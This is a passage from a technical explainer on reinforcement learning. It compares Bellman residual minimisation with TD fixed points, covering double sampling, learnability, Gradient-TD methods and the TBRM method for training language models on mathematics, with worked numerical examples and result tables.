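They also proved that a little randomness does only a little harm, provided that the approximator can represent the true values. The argument has three steps:

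- The learned function's mean squared Bellman error is at most its mean squared TD error, because a variance can't be negative.
- Its mean squared TD error is at most that of the true function plus ε, where ε covers limited data and incomplete training.
- The true function has no Bellman error, so its mean squared TD error is only the variance of its target, γ² times the average variance of the next state's true value. (The paper prints γ, but squaring the error gives γ².)

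The learned function's Bellman error is therefore at most this variance plus ε. In the A-split example, the limit is 1/8 and the actual error is 1/32. Randomness in the transition raises the limit above ε only if the possible next states have different true values.

The experiments used three standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain-Car), balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-Pole) and swinging up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot). Both methods used the same small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and each collected its own data. Averaged over ten runs, residual minimisation compared favourably with Q-learning on Mountain-Car and Acrobot and did much better on Cart-Pole.

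The second sample is needed when transitions are random, whether or not they are nonlinear. The motion in these problems is strongly nonlinear but deterministic, so a second sample from the same state and action would match the first. In the A-split example, a coin toss picks the next state, so a second sample can differ.

Saleh and Jiang then replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones. At their 40% setting, the environment carried out a random action 40% of the time and the chosen action otherwise. As they increased the randomness on Mountain-Car, Q-learning performed slightly worse, which they attribute to the task becoming harder. Residual minimisation deteriorated gradually but much further, as expected from the variance term.

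Removing the bias didn't make the method reliable in every deterministic problem. In another test, Q-learning collected 1.875 million steps of data, and both methods then learned from that fixed dataset. Q-learning still worked, but residual minimisation became much worse on Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car and failed completely on Acrobot. Saleh and Jiang suspect that the data covered some important states and actions too thinly. They illustrate the problem with a short chain of states in which the dataset never includes one of the two actions. The complete gradient can reduce an error by changing the value of the next action, and if that action is missing from the data, no later observation corrects the change. Q-learning only updates the values of actions that the agent took.

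Raising each error to the tenth power instead of squaring it makes the largest errors count for much more. A version trained this way learned useful behaviour on Acrobot, but its training data also had more exploration, so the exponent may not be the only reason it succeeded.

### Why language models fit the method

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, the next state is the same text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic.

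The model's policy is usually random, but once it has picked a token, only one text can result. An error defined for a state and action together therefore needs only one next state. The value of that next state depends on all the tokens that could follow, but the model computes a score for every one of them, so the method can combine the scores exactly instead of sampling a token.

In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these properties to train models on mathematical reasoning. Their method, TBRM, maximises the reward for a complete response minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from a reference model (the model before this training).

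They use the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, as the action values Q(s,a). The value of a text s and the probability π(a|s) of choosing token a are then

v̂(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), and log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v̂(s)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This means that one network provides both the values and the policy. With π_ref for the reference model's probabilities and γ = 1, the Bellman equation is

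Q(s,a) = reward/β + log π_ref(a|s) + v̂(s′)

Moving everything to the left and replacing Q(s,a) with v̂(s) + log π(a|s) gives the error for one token:

v̂(s) − v̂(s′) + log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − reward/β

Squaring this for each token would be ordinary residual minimisation. But a mathematics problem usually provides only one reward, for the finished answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore add up the errors over the whole response before squaring. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. If s₁ is the prompt and R is the reward for the response, the loss is the average over responses of

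(v̂(s₁) + Σ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − R/β)²

where the sum runs over the tokens in the response.

To check this, suppose β = 1 and the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, with v̂(s₁) = 0.620. The expression inside the square is then 0.620 + 0.380 − 1 = 0 for the correct response and 0.620 − 0.620 − 0 = 0 for the wrong one. It is zero for each response separately, so a single response per prompt is enough and the loss contains no extra variance.

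Yuan and colleagues proved that minimising this loss leads to a nearly optimal policy, even if a different policy generated the data. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, a model that can represent the optimal values, and data that covers what the learned policies do. It also shows that the penalty for small differences between the two policies adds up from token to token rather than multiplying, even over thousands of tokens.

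### Results on mathematics problems

The experiments trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 competition problems with whole-number answers. Training lasted 760 steps, with 128 prompts per step, responses of up to 2,048 tokens and β = 0.002. At this β, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e⁵⁰⁰, so it is practically the reference model restricted to correct answers.

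The baselines were two widely used methods that adjust the policy directly. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to estimate values and limits the size of each policy change. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved, with the plain average of the six tests in the last column.

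| Method | Responses per prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
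| TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

With one response per prompt, the smaller model averaged 32.9 with PPO and 33.8 with TBRM. With four, it averaged 34.6 with GRPO and 35.3 with TBRM. TBRM's average was about one point higher in all four comparisons across the two models, but it scored lower on some tests. For example, PPO did better on AIME 2024 with the larger model, and GRPO did better on OlympiadBench with the smaller one. These differences are small. On MATH500, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of its 500 problems alone.

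The computational savings were clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less graphics memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast, mainly because it has no second network to train. It ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, but scored about one point lower on average.

These results show that residual minimisation can work at this scale when one draw is enough. They don't compare it with the TD fixed point, because neither PPO nor GRPO trains its policy by solving the fixed-point equation. A small example in the same paper comes closer to that comparison, using a version of TBRM that holds v̂(s₁) at its previous value during each round of fitting, much as TD learning holds its target constant.

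The task is a single choice between actions with rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 0.1. The only candidate pairs of action values are (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the second is correct. The example omits the reference model and sums the squared errors for both actions. The full loss is 100 for the first pair and 0 for the second. If the learner starts with the first pair and holds that pair's value of 0.69 constant, the losses become 100 and about 173, so the learner never switches. This two-candidate example shows that the frozen version can get stuck, but not how often this would happen in practice.

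### When tools or users respond at random

Many language models now work as agents that run programs, search the web or talk to users between messages. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, the next state is the old text plus the agent's action and the tool's output. Joining the three is deterministic, but the output may not be. A search engine can return different pages for the same query, and two users can answer the same question differently.

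*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly assumes that the environment's execution and feedback are deterministic. This is reasonable for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but less so for a live website or a person. *Turn-PPO* (2025) starts from the fact that agents can't fully control these interactions, which makes training estimates noisier. Yuan and colleagues allow for a user's next message in their general description of the state, but assume deterministic transitions when they derive their loss and prove that it works.

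If a loss squares each token's error separately, random responses directly cause the A-split problem. Suppose a search finds the right page half the time. The learner then sets the value of the text too low when it contains the right page and too high when it doesn't, because bringing the two values closer together reduces the variance.

Adding up the errors over a whole response changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the search alone decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, and β = 0.002. The best value for the prompt is 250, the average of 500 and 0. The total error is −250 after a successful search and +250 after a failed one, so the loss is 62,500 instead of zero, even though no policy could do better.

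This noise affects training through the tokens that the model writes after the search. The update raises the probability of those tokens when the search succeeds and lowers it when the search fails. If the current model wrote the tokens, these changes cancel on average, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and pushing up every token as often as the model chooses it has no overall effect. The optimal policy therefore remains a point where the average update is zero. The experiments on mathematics problems generated new responses at every step, so the changes would also cancel if that procedure were used with random tools.

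The changes generally don't cancel if the responses come from an older model or another source, because the tokens then appear in different proportions. The average update can then move the model away from the optimal policy, just as the one-sample update moved B away from 1. Random responses therefore undermine one of TBRM's main attractions, the guarantee that it can learn from any policy's data.

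Training programs for agents can sometimes draw a second sample of the next state. If an agent works inside a self-contained software environment, the program can save a snapshot before a tool call, run the call, restore the snapshot and run the call again. A real person gives only one reply to each message, and asking again would start from a different state because the person would remember the first time.

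## Can the Bellman error be estimated from experience at all?

An agent can avoid the double-sampling bias by sampling two transitions from the same state, but only if it can tell that the state is the same. Two corridors may look identical to a robot's sensors and still lead to different rooms. In such cases, even unlimited experience doesn't determine the Bellman error. Sutton and Barto call this "probably the strongest reason not to seek it" as an objective. Their argument assumes that the learner sees only features. A learner that records the states themselves can use a second function to estimate the Bellman error from single transitions.

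### Two states that look alike

Sutton and Barto's A-presplit example moves the coin toss in the A-split example to before the run begins. Half the runs start in state A1, which always leads to B, and half start in A2, which always leads to C. As before, the only reward is 1 on leaving B, and γ = 1. A1 and A2 have the same features, so they share one estimate, while B and C each have their own.

The true values are 1 for A1 and B, and 0 for A2 and C, so the best shared value for the two A states is 1/2. With estimates of 1/2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the Bellman error is +1/2 in A1 and −1/2 in A2. The loss squares these errors separately because they belong to different states, whereas in the A-split example they were the two possible TD errors of a single state and averaged to zero.

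| Values of A, B, C | Mean squared TD error, both examples | Mean squared Bellman error, A-split | Mean squared Bellman error, A-presplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

In A-presplit, the Bellman error is smallest when the values are 1/2 for A1 and A2, 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. On runs through B, the estimates have to rise from 1/2 to a final reward of 1, and the sum of squared errors is smallest when the two steps are equal. The one-sample method gave the same values in the A-split example because of a sampling mistake, but here they are the true minimum. Double sampling makes no difference, because a second draw from A1 would only give B again.

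TD learning settles at the values 1/2, 1 and 0 in both examples. It averages the TD error over all visits to states that look like A, and this average is the same whether the coin toss comes before or after the start.

### Identical data, different answers

Sutton and Barto call a quantity learnable if unlimited experience determines it, where experience means the features, actions and rewards that the learner observes. The two A examples show that the mean squared Bellman error isn't learnable. In both, the learner sees A, then B or C with equal probability, then the final reward. But the same estimates have an error of 0 in one example and 1/8 in the other, and the estimates that minimise the error also differ.

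Their own proof uses two processes that run forever. The first has two states:

- A always leads to B, with reward 0.
- B leads to itself with reward −1 or to A with reward 1, with equal probability.

The second has three states, of which B1 and B2 look the same:

- A leads to B1 or B2 with equal probability, with reward 0.
- B1 always leads to A, with reward 1.
- B2 leads to B1 or B2 with equal probability, with reward −1.

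In both processes, the learner sees an A followed by a 0, and then one or more Bs. Each B is followed by −1 except the last, which is followed by 1. The probability of exactly k Bs in a row is 2⁻ᵏ.

Estimates of zero are exactly right in the first process. In the second, the true values are 0 for A, 1 for B1 and −1 for B2, so zero is still the best shared value for the B states. But if a is the estimate for A and b the estimate for both B states, the Bellman errors are

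- A: γb − a
- B1: 1 + γa − b
- B2: −1 + γb − b

At a = b = 0 these are 0, 1 and −1. The process spends equal time in its three states, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a lower minimum at

a = −γ/(1 + γ + γ²), b = γ/(2(1 + γ + γ²))

With γ = 0.9, this is a ≈ −0.33 and b ≈ 0.17, where the error is about 0.52.

As γ approaches 1, the formulas approach −1/3 and 1/6. Sutton and Barto give the limit as (−1/2, 0). At γ = 1 exactly, the errors depend only on the difference between a and b, so every pair with b = a + 1/2 is a minimiser, including theirs. The discrepancy doesn't affect their argument, which requires only a nonzero answer.

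A has its own weight, so its estimate could be the correct value of 0, but the state before it makes the estimate wrong. B1 leads to A with a reward of 1, so b should be about 1 higher than a. But A leads to the B states with no reward, so a should also be about equal to b. The minimum is a compromise that raises b a little and lowers a. With γ = 0.9, the error on the transition out of A grows from 0 to 0.48, while the error on the transition from B1 to A shrinks from 1 to 0.54. Information also flowed backwards in this way in Baird's hall problem, but later updates could correct it there, whereas here it is part of the final answer.

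### Why the value error is still usable

The mean squared value error isn't learnable either. Suppose one process has a single state that gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random. Another has two look-alike states, one always giving 0 and the other always 2, and moves to either with equal probability. Both produce the same random stream of 0s and 2s.

With γ = 0, the true value is 1 in the first process, and the true values are 0 and 2 in the second. A shared estimate of w = 1 therefore has a value error of 0 in the first process and 1 in the second, even though it is the best estimate in both.

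This is no coincidence. With on-policy data, the learner can measure the mean squared return error, the average squared difference between its estimate and the discounted total reward that actually followed. Sutton and Barto show that

mean squared return error = mean squared value error + variance of the returns

where the variance is measured around each state's true value. In this example the left side is (w − 1)² + 1 for both processes. In the first, the value error is (w − 1)² and the variance is 1. In the second, the value error is (w − 1)² + 1 and the variance is 0. The data can't show how the total divides, but the variance never depends on w, so minimising the total also minimises the value error.

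The mean squared TD error is likewise the sum of the mean squared Bellman error and the variance of the target. When the value estimates are 1/2, 1 and 0, the total is 1/8 in both examples, but it is all variance in A-split and all Bellman error in A-presplit. Because the variance depends on the weights, two problems with the same mean squared TD error can have Bellman errors that are minimised by different weights.

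### When the learner records the states

Sutton and Barto conclude that minimising the Bellman error requires access to the underlying states, and note that a learner that observed those states could estimate the otherwise unlearnable quantities. Learners often do observe them. A chess program has the complete position in memory even if its value function uses only a few features of it. If a learner in A-presplit records whether each run began in A1 or A2, it soon finds that A1 always leads to B and can calculate the Bellman error at A1.

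However, the Bellman error in A-presplit is still smallest when B and C are valued at 3/4 and 1/4, respectively. Recording the states makes the error measurable but doesn't improve the values that minimise it.

Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the counterexample gives the value function only part of the state but defines the Bellman error using all of it. If the learner can't observe the whole state, they argue, the error should also use only what it can observe. Their Identifiable Bellman Error averages the TD error over all visits with the same features, squares that average, and then averages the squares over the different features that occur.

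This loss depends only on observable data, so it is the same for any two processes the learner can't tell apart. In both A examples it is zero at 1/2, 1 and 0, and in both of the endless processes it is zero at a = b = 0. It is never larger than the mean squared Bellman error, because errors in look-alike states can cancel before they are squared.

Patterson and colleagues replace the original loss with a different one, and do not show that the original is learnable. The two losses are equal when the features identify the state. Otherwise they can be lowest at different values, and in these examples the replacement is lowest at the TD fixed point.

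### Removing the variance with a second function

In a large problem, seeing the states isn't enough to estimate the Bellman error, because the learner may visit each one only once. In 2008, András Antos, Csaba Szepesvári and Rémi Munos proposed estimating the variance of the target and subtracting it from the mean squared TD error, which exceeds the mean squared Bellman error by that amount. Jiang and Xie describe this method in their survey.

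To do this, it fits a second function g that predicts the target from the current state. The best possible prediction is the average target, Tv̂, and the mean squared error that remains is the variance. The method therefore chooses v̂ to minimise

E[(v̂(s) − reward − γv̂(s′))²] − min over g of E[(g(s) − reward − γv̂(s′))²]

Each average uses only one next state per transition. In the A-split example with the true values, the target on leaving A is 1 or 0. The best prediction is 1/2, which leaves a squared error of 1/4 on half of all transitions, or an average of 1/8 overall. The loss is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. If B and C are instead given the values 3/4 and 1/4, the loss is 1/16 − 1/32 = 1/32. These are the correct Bellman errors, and the true values now have the lower loss.

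Later methods use an equivalent form based on the identity

y² = max over h of (2yh − h²)

which holds because 2yh − h² equals y² − (y − h)², and this is largest when h = y. If y is the Bellman error at a state and the learner can choose a different h for each state, the mean squared Bellman error becomes

max over h of E[2δh(s) − h(s)²]

Each product is now linear in the TD error δ, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed h. The best h(s) is the Bellman error. This is the same calculation as before with h = g − v̂, so h predicts the target minus the current estimate, whereas g predicts the target.

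Both forms are minimax problems. The learner adjusts v̂ to reduce the loss. It also adjusts the second function to increase the loss, so that the loss accounts for all of the Bellman error.

### How rich the second function must be

In practice, g comes from a limited set of functions, such as weighted sums of features or neural networks of a given size. For the loss to be correct, this set must contain Tv̂ for every candidate v̂. If v̂ and g come from the same set, applying the Bellman operator to any function in the set must give a function that is also in the set. Jiang and Xie call this Bellman completeness.

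If the set for g is too small, even the best g fits the target poorly. The method then subtracts the error from this poor fit as well as the error from randomness in the target, so the loss is lower than the true mean squared Bellman error by the squared distance from Tv̂ to the nearest available g.

For example, in the two-state chain with one shared value w, Tv̂ is 0.9w in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If g can take a separate value in each state, it matches both, and the loss is smallest at w = 0.990. If g must also be constant, the subtraction leaves only the projected Bellman error, (0.5 − 0.55w)², which is zero at the TD fixed point, w = 0.909.

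Patterson and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If h is restricted to a convex set, such as all weighted sums of some features, the loss becomes the squared length of the Bellman error's projection onto that set. For linear functions, Jiang and Xie note that the variance-removing method then has the same solution as least-squares TD, which calculates the TD fixed point directly. A method called Bellman residual minimisation can therefore arrive at the TD fixed point instead.

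With too little data, a very flexible g causes the opposite problem. If each state appears once and g can take any value there, g matches every observed target exactly, so the estimated variance is zero and the loss is again the mean squared TD error, with its one-sample bias. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a function like h, which must be rich enough to detect violations of the Bellman equation but structured enough to give a workable estimator.

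Completeness is also awkward to satisfy because adding functions to the set can break it. In the chain, the set containing only the true values (0.9, 1) is complete, since T leaves them unchanged. Adding the function (0, 0) breaks completeness, because T turns it into (0, 1), which isn't in the set. Adding (0, 1) as well restores completeness, because T turns that into (0.9, 1). In ordinary regression, enlarging the set never moves the best available fit further from the truth. Jiang and Xie say the lack of a similar guarantee for completeness is one reason choosing between models is so hard when learning from fixed data.

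Completeness is guaranteed if expected rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features of the state and action, because applying the Bellman operator to any function then gives a linear function of those features. But a complete set of linear functions also contains the true values, so both targets equal them whenever the TD equation has a unique solution. To estimate the Bellman error where the two targets differ, the learner needs a richer set for g than for v̂.

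### How much data it takes

Jiang and Xie give a guarantee for a finite set of N candidate functions under completeness. If the learner minimises the variance-removing loss exactly on n independent transitions, then with probability at least 1 − p the mean squared Bellman error of its answer is at most a constant times

V² log(N/p)/n

where V is the largest possible discounted sum of rewards. Doubling the data halves the bound. The number of candidates matters much less: at p = 0.01, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the bound by only 60%.

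Real programs don't solve a minimax problem exactly. They usually alternate small steps, moving the weights of v̂ downhill and those of the second function uphill. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, analyse this procedure for a problem in which the agent also chooses actions. Their Bellman equation uses a smooth version of the maximum over actions, much like the log-sum in the language-model method from the previous section. The second function ζ(s,a) predicts only the value of the next state, because the reward is already fixed by the state and action. The loss averages

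δ² − γ²(v̂(s′) − ζ(s,a))²

After T training steps on n independent transitions, the expected loss provably exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a constant over T plus a constant over n. Earlier analyses either assumed an exact solution or, for step-by-step training, gave a rate of about 1/√n, at which halving the bound takes four times as much data.

The proof requires that the gradient can't become small while the loss is still far from its minimum. Kang and Jang can guarantee this only for relatively wide neural networks. The second function must also be rich enough to predict the average next value accurately. If the mean squared error of this prediction can be as large as ε, the guarantee on the true Bellman error weakens by γ²ε.

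They tested the rate on a problem with five states and three actions, small enough that they could calculate the true Bellman error exactly. They trained networks with 8 to 32 hidden units on 100 to 6,400 transitions and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. From 200 transitions upwards, the excess error fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/n, including when all the data came from one continuous run. This supports the predicted rate, but a problem with 15 state-action pairs is weak evidence about the large problems that require approximation.

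### Descending the projected error from single samples

The projected Bellman error doesn't depend on hidden states, because it involves only averages of observable quantities. If d is the average TD update E[δx(s)] and C = Φ′ΞΦ is the matrix of average products of features, its squared length is

d′C⁻¹d

With linear features this is zero exactly at the TD fixed point, where d = 0. Gradient-TD methods, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2009, descend this loss. A downhill step on half of it changes w by α times

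E[(x(s) − γx(s′))x(s)′]C⁻¹d

The next state appears both in the first average and in d, so multiplying single-sample estimates of the two would bring back the double-sampling bias. Gradient-TD methods avoid this by keeping a running estimate of the product C⁻¹d in a second list of weights, u. This product is also the least-squares solution for predicting the TD error from the features. If h(s) is the prediction, the weighted sum of the features x(s) with weights u, then after each transition the learner updates

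u ← u + η(δ − h(s))x(s)

where η is a second step size. It can then use h(s) in the main update:

w ← w + α h(s)(x(s) − γx(s′))

Sutton and Barto call this algorithm GTD2. It is Baird's residual gradient with a learned prediction h(s) in place of the Bellman error e(s). Because h(s) doesn't depend on which next state follows, one sample of x(s′) is enough.

With the same update rule for w, the target again depends on what the second function, h, can represent. In the two-state chain with a shared value, x(s) − γx(s′) is 0.1 on leaving state 1 and 1 on leaving state 2. If h uses the same constant feature, it is a single number that settles at the average TD error, 0.5 − 0.55w. The average update is then 0.55(0.5 − 0.55w), which is zero at w = 0.909. If h instead has a separate value for each state, its values settle at the two Bellman errors, −0.1w and 1 − w. The average update is then ½(0.1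 × (−0.1w) + (1 − w)), which is zero at w = 0.990.

A variant called TDC (TD with gradient correction) usually works slightly better, according to Sutton and Barto:

w ← w + α(δx(s) − γh(s)x(s′))

This is the TD(0) update with a correction for the effect of the weights on the target. Once u has settled, this update is the same on average as GTD2's. Both methods can also learn from off-policy data if they multiply each update by the action's probability under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data.

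These methods therefore reach the TD fixed point by descending a loss that the learner can estimate, even where TD(0) would diverge. They require roughly twice the computation and a second step size to tune. Convergence proofs typically assume that u is updated on a much faster timescale than w, so that h is always nearly up to date.

Stability also doesn't guarantee fast progress. Sutton and Barto ran TDC on a seven-state version of Baird's star problem with α = 0.005 and η = 0.05. The projected Bellman error fell towards zero, but after 1,000 iterations the error in the values was still almost 2. The weights were moving towards a correct solution extremely slowly, because the projected Bellman error was so close to zero that its gradient was small.

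## Where does each method settle when the true values cannot be represented?

Gradient-TD methods can reach the TD fixed point even where TD(0) diverges, so stability alone doesn't settle the choice between the two targets. With linear features, both targets have exact formulas, and each gives a projection of the true values onto the functions that the features can represent. The two projections run in different directions, so they give different answers, and in general neither answer is the representable function closest to the true values.

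### Solving for the weights

Write e for the vector of Bellman errors, r − LΦw. At the TD fixed point the average TD update is zero:

Φ′Ξ(r − LΦw) = 0

Moving the term with w to the other side and inverting the matrix in front of it gives

w_TD = (Φ′ΞLΦ)⁻¹Φ′Ξr

Residual minimisation has the loss e′Ξe, whose gradient is zero when

(LΦ)′Ξ(r − LΦw) = 0, which gives w_BR = (Φ′L′ΞLΦ)⁻¹Φ′L′Ξr

The formula for w_BR is an ordinary weighted regression that predicts the reward in each state from that state's row of LΦ, which is x(s) − γE[x(s′)].

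On the two-state chain with one shared value, LΦ has entries 0.1 and 1, so the formulas give 1/(0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.909 and 1/(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.990, as before.

### Which Bellman errors cancel

Two vectors a and b are orthogonal under the weighting ξ if a′Ξb = 0. The TD fixed point makes the Bellman error orthogonal to every feature, while residual minimisation makes it orthogonal to every column of LΦ.

The difference is easiest to see for a feature that belongs to a single state s, with value 1 there and 0 elsewhere. TD's condition for this feature is ξ(s)e(s) = 0, so the Bellman error at s is exactly zero, whatever happens in other states. For residual minimisation the condition is

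ξ(s)e(s) = γ Σ ξ(s′)P(s′,s)e(s′)

where the sum runs over the states s′ that can lead to s. The error at s has to balance the discounted errors in the states before it. This is why residual minimisation sets B to 3/4 in the A-presplit example, where the errors at A1 and B are then both 1/4.

Scherrer describes a family of problems that favour TD. Suppose each state in a group has its own feature and leads only to states in the group. Other states lead into the group and have to share features. TD then gives the states in the group their true values, because their Bellman errors are all zero. Residual minimisation generally distorts these values to reduce the errors in the states that lead into the group. This could seriously harm an agent's choice of actions, because that choice may depend on future costs within the group.

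### What the TD fixed point ignores

Scherrer's identity divides the squared Bellman error into the squared projected error and a part that the features can't express. To prove it, split the Bellman error itself in two:

Tv̂ − v̂ = (ΠTv̂ − v̂) + (Tv̂ − ΠTv̂)

The first bracket is a weighted sum of features, because ΠTv̂ and v̂ both are. The second is what remains of Tv̂ after a regression on the features, and it is orthogonal to all of them:

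Φ′Ξ(I − Π) = Φ′Ξ − Φ′ΞΦ(Φ′ΞΦ)⁻¹Φ′Ξ = 0

The two brackets are therefore orthogonal to each other, so the cross term vanishes when we square their sum, and the identity follows.

Patterson and colleagues call the squared length of the second bracket the projection penalty. The TD fixed point makes the first bracket zero but does not limit the penalty. The Bellman operator can move v̂ far from anything the features can represent, as long as the projection maps the result back to v̂.

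### An example with features 1 and 2

An example from Scherrer shows that the penalty can be very large. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to itself. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimates are w and 2w. This is the problem that Sutton and Barto credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, but with rewards added and no chance of the run ending.

Let the two states have equal weight, γ = 0.8, and the rewards be 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true value of state 2 is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and that of state 1 is 0.8 × 5 = 4. No w gives both, because 5 isn't twice 4. The closest fit minimises ½(4 − w)² + ½(5 − 2w)², which gives w = (4 + 2 × 5)/5 = 2.8.

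The Bellman errors are

- state 1: 0 + 0.8 × 2w − w = 0.6w
- state 2: 1 + 0.8 × 2w − 2w = 1 − 0.4w

TD and residual minimisation each set a weighted sum of the two Bellman errors, 0.6w and 1 − 0.4w, to zero. TD weights the errors by the features, 1 and 2, which gives 0.6w + 2(1 − 0.4w) = 0, so w = 10. Residual minimisation weights them by the entries of LΦ, −0.6 and 0.4, which gives −0.6 × 0.6w + 0.4(1 − 0.4w) = 0, so w = 0.4/0.52 ≈ 0.77.

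| | Estimates (true values 4 and 5) | Bellman errors | Mean squared value error | Mean squared Bellman error | Projected Bellman error, squared | Projection penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fit, w = 2.8 | 2.8, 5.6 | 1.68, −0.12 | 0.9 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| TD fixed point, w = 10 | 10, 20 | 6, −3 | 130.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Smallest Bellman error, w ≈ 0.77 | 0.77, 1.54 | 0.46, 0.69 | 11.2 | 0.346 | 0.341 | 0.005 |

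Both methods settle on poor estimates. TD's are 2.5 and 4 times the true values, and residual minimisation's are less than a third of the true values.

The last two columns of the table show why the answers are so far apart. For any w they are

- projected Bellman error, squared: 0.4(1 − 0.1w)²
- projection penalty: 0.4(0.8w − 0.5)²

The penalty is far more sensitive to w than the projected error is. Moving w from 0.77 to 10 reduces the projected error by 0.34 but increases the penalty by 22.5. Residual minimisation therefore settles close to w = 0.625, where the penalty is zero, while TD settles at w = 10, where the projected error is zero.

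TD(0) is stable here. Its average update is 1 − 0.1w, which is positive when w is below 10 and negative when w is above 10, so with small steps w approaches 10 from any starting point. This answer is poor because the states are weighted equally, which is off-policy. A learner that followed the policy would spend almost all its time in state 2. If state 2 has nine-tenths of the weight, the fixed point is w ≈ 2.73, close to the best fit for that weighting, 2.54.

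### When the TD equation has no single answer

For other discounts, the same two conditions give

w_TD = 2/(5 − 6γ) and w_BR = (2 − 2γ)/((1 − 2γ)² + (2 − 2γ)²)

| γ | True values | Closest fit | TD fixed point | Smallest Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4, 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 5/6 | 5, 6 | 3.4 | none | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9, 10 | 5.8 | −5 | 0.29 |

At γ = 0.5 the value of state 2 is twice that of state 1, so the feature can represent the true values, and both methods find them. As γ rises towards 5/6, w_TD grows without limit. At 5/6 the matrix Φ′ΞLΦ is zero and the TD equation becomes 0 × w = 1, which has no solution.

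Above 5/6 there is a solution again, but it is negative even though no reward is negative. TD(0) would move away from it, while least-squares TD would return it. The closest fit remains reasonable throughout, so the features don't cause this problem. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) notes that an off-policy fixed point can be arbitrarily inaccurate even when the features fit the true values well.

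Residual minimisation always has a solution, and it is unique if no feature is redundant. TD has no such guarantee. In the example, no feature is redundant and every state has positive weight, but TD's matrix is zero at γ = 5/6. Some authors have thought that TD had the same guarantee, including Schoknecht, whose *Optimality of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Linear Function Approximation* (2002) states that these two conditions make the matrix invertible.

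In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) give the missing condition, rank invariance, which means that Φ′ΞLΦ has the same rank (number of independent columns) as Φ. The TD equation has a solution for every set of rewards exactly when rank invariance holds. That solution is unique exactly when, in addition, no feature is redundant. In the example, rank invariance fails at γ = 5/6, where Φ′ΞLΦ has rank 0 but Φ has rank 1.

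Wu and colleagues consider the condition mild because it fails only at a few exact values of γ. But TD's error can also be large when γ is close to one of those values. At γ = 0.8 the condition holds, and TD's squared error is still 145 times the smallest possible.

When rank invariance fails, TD can also have more than one fixed point. Suppose γ stays at 5/6 but the rewards change to 2 and −1. The true values are then −3 and −6, which the feature represents exactly with w = −3, and residual minimisation finds this weight. The Bellman errors are 2 + (2/3)w and −1 − (1/3)w. The first plus twice the second is zero for every w, so every weight is a TD fixed point. The guarantee that TD finds representable values therefore requires the TD fixed-point equation to have a unique solution.

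The fixed point doesn't depend on which of several common algorithms the learner uses to look for it. Wu and colleagues show that these algorithms all solve the same equation, Φ′ΞLΦw = Φ′Ξr, by repeating

w ← w + MΦ′Ξ(r − LΦw)

with different matrices M. For the average TD(0) update, M is the step size α times the identity. For complete least-squares refitting in every round, it is (Φ′ΞΦ)⁻¹. A target network, which is a copy of the weights that the learner holds fixed in the target for several steps at a time, gives a matrix in between. In the example with γ = 0.8, complete refitting amounts to w ← 0.96w + 0.4, which takes about 17 rounds to halve the distance to 10.

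The choice of M affects whether the learner reaches the fixed point and how quickly. With several weights, TD(0) can converge where complete refitting diverges, and the reverse can also happen.

### Closest by a different measure

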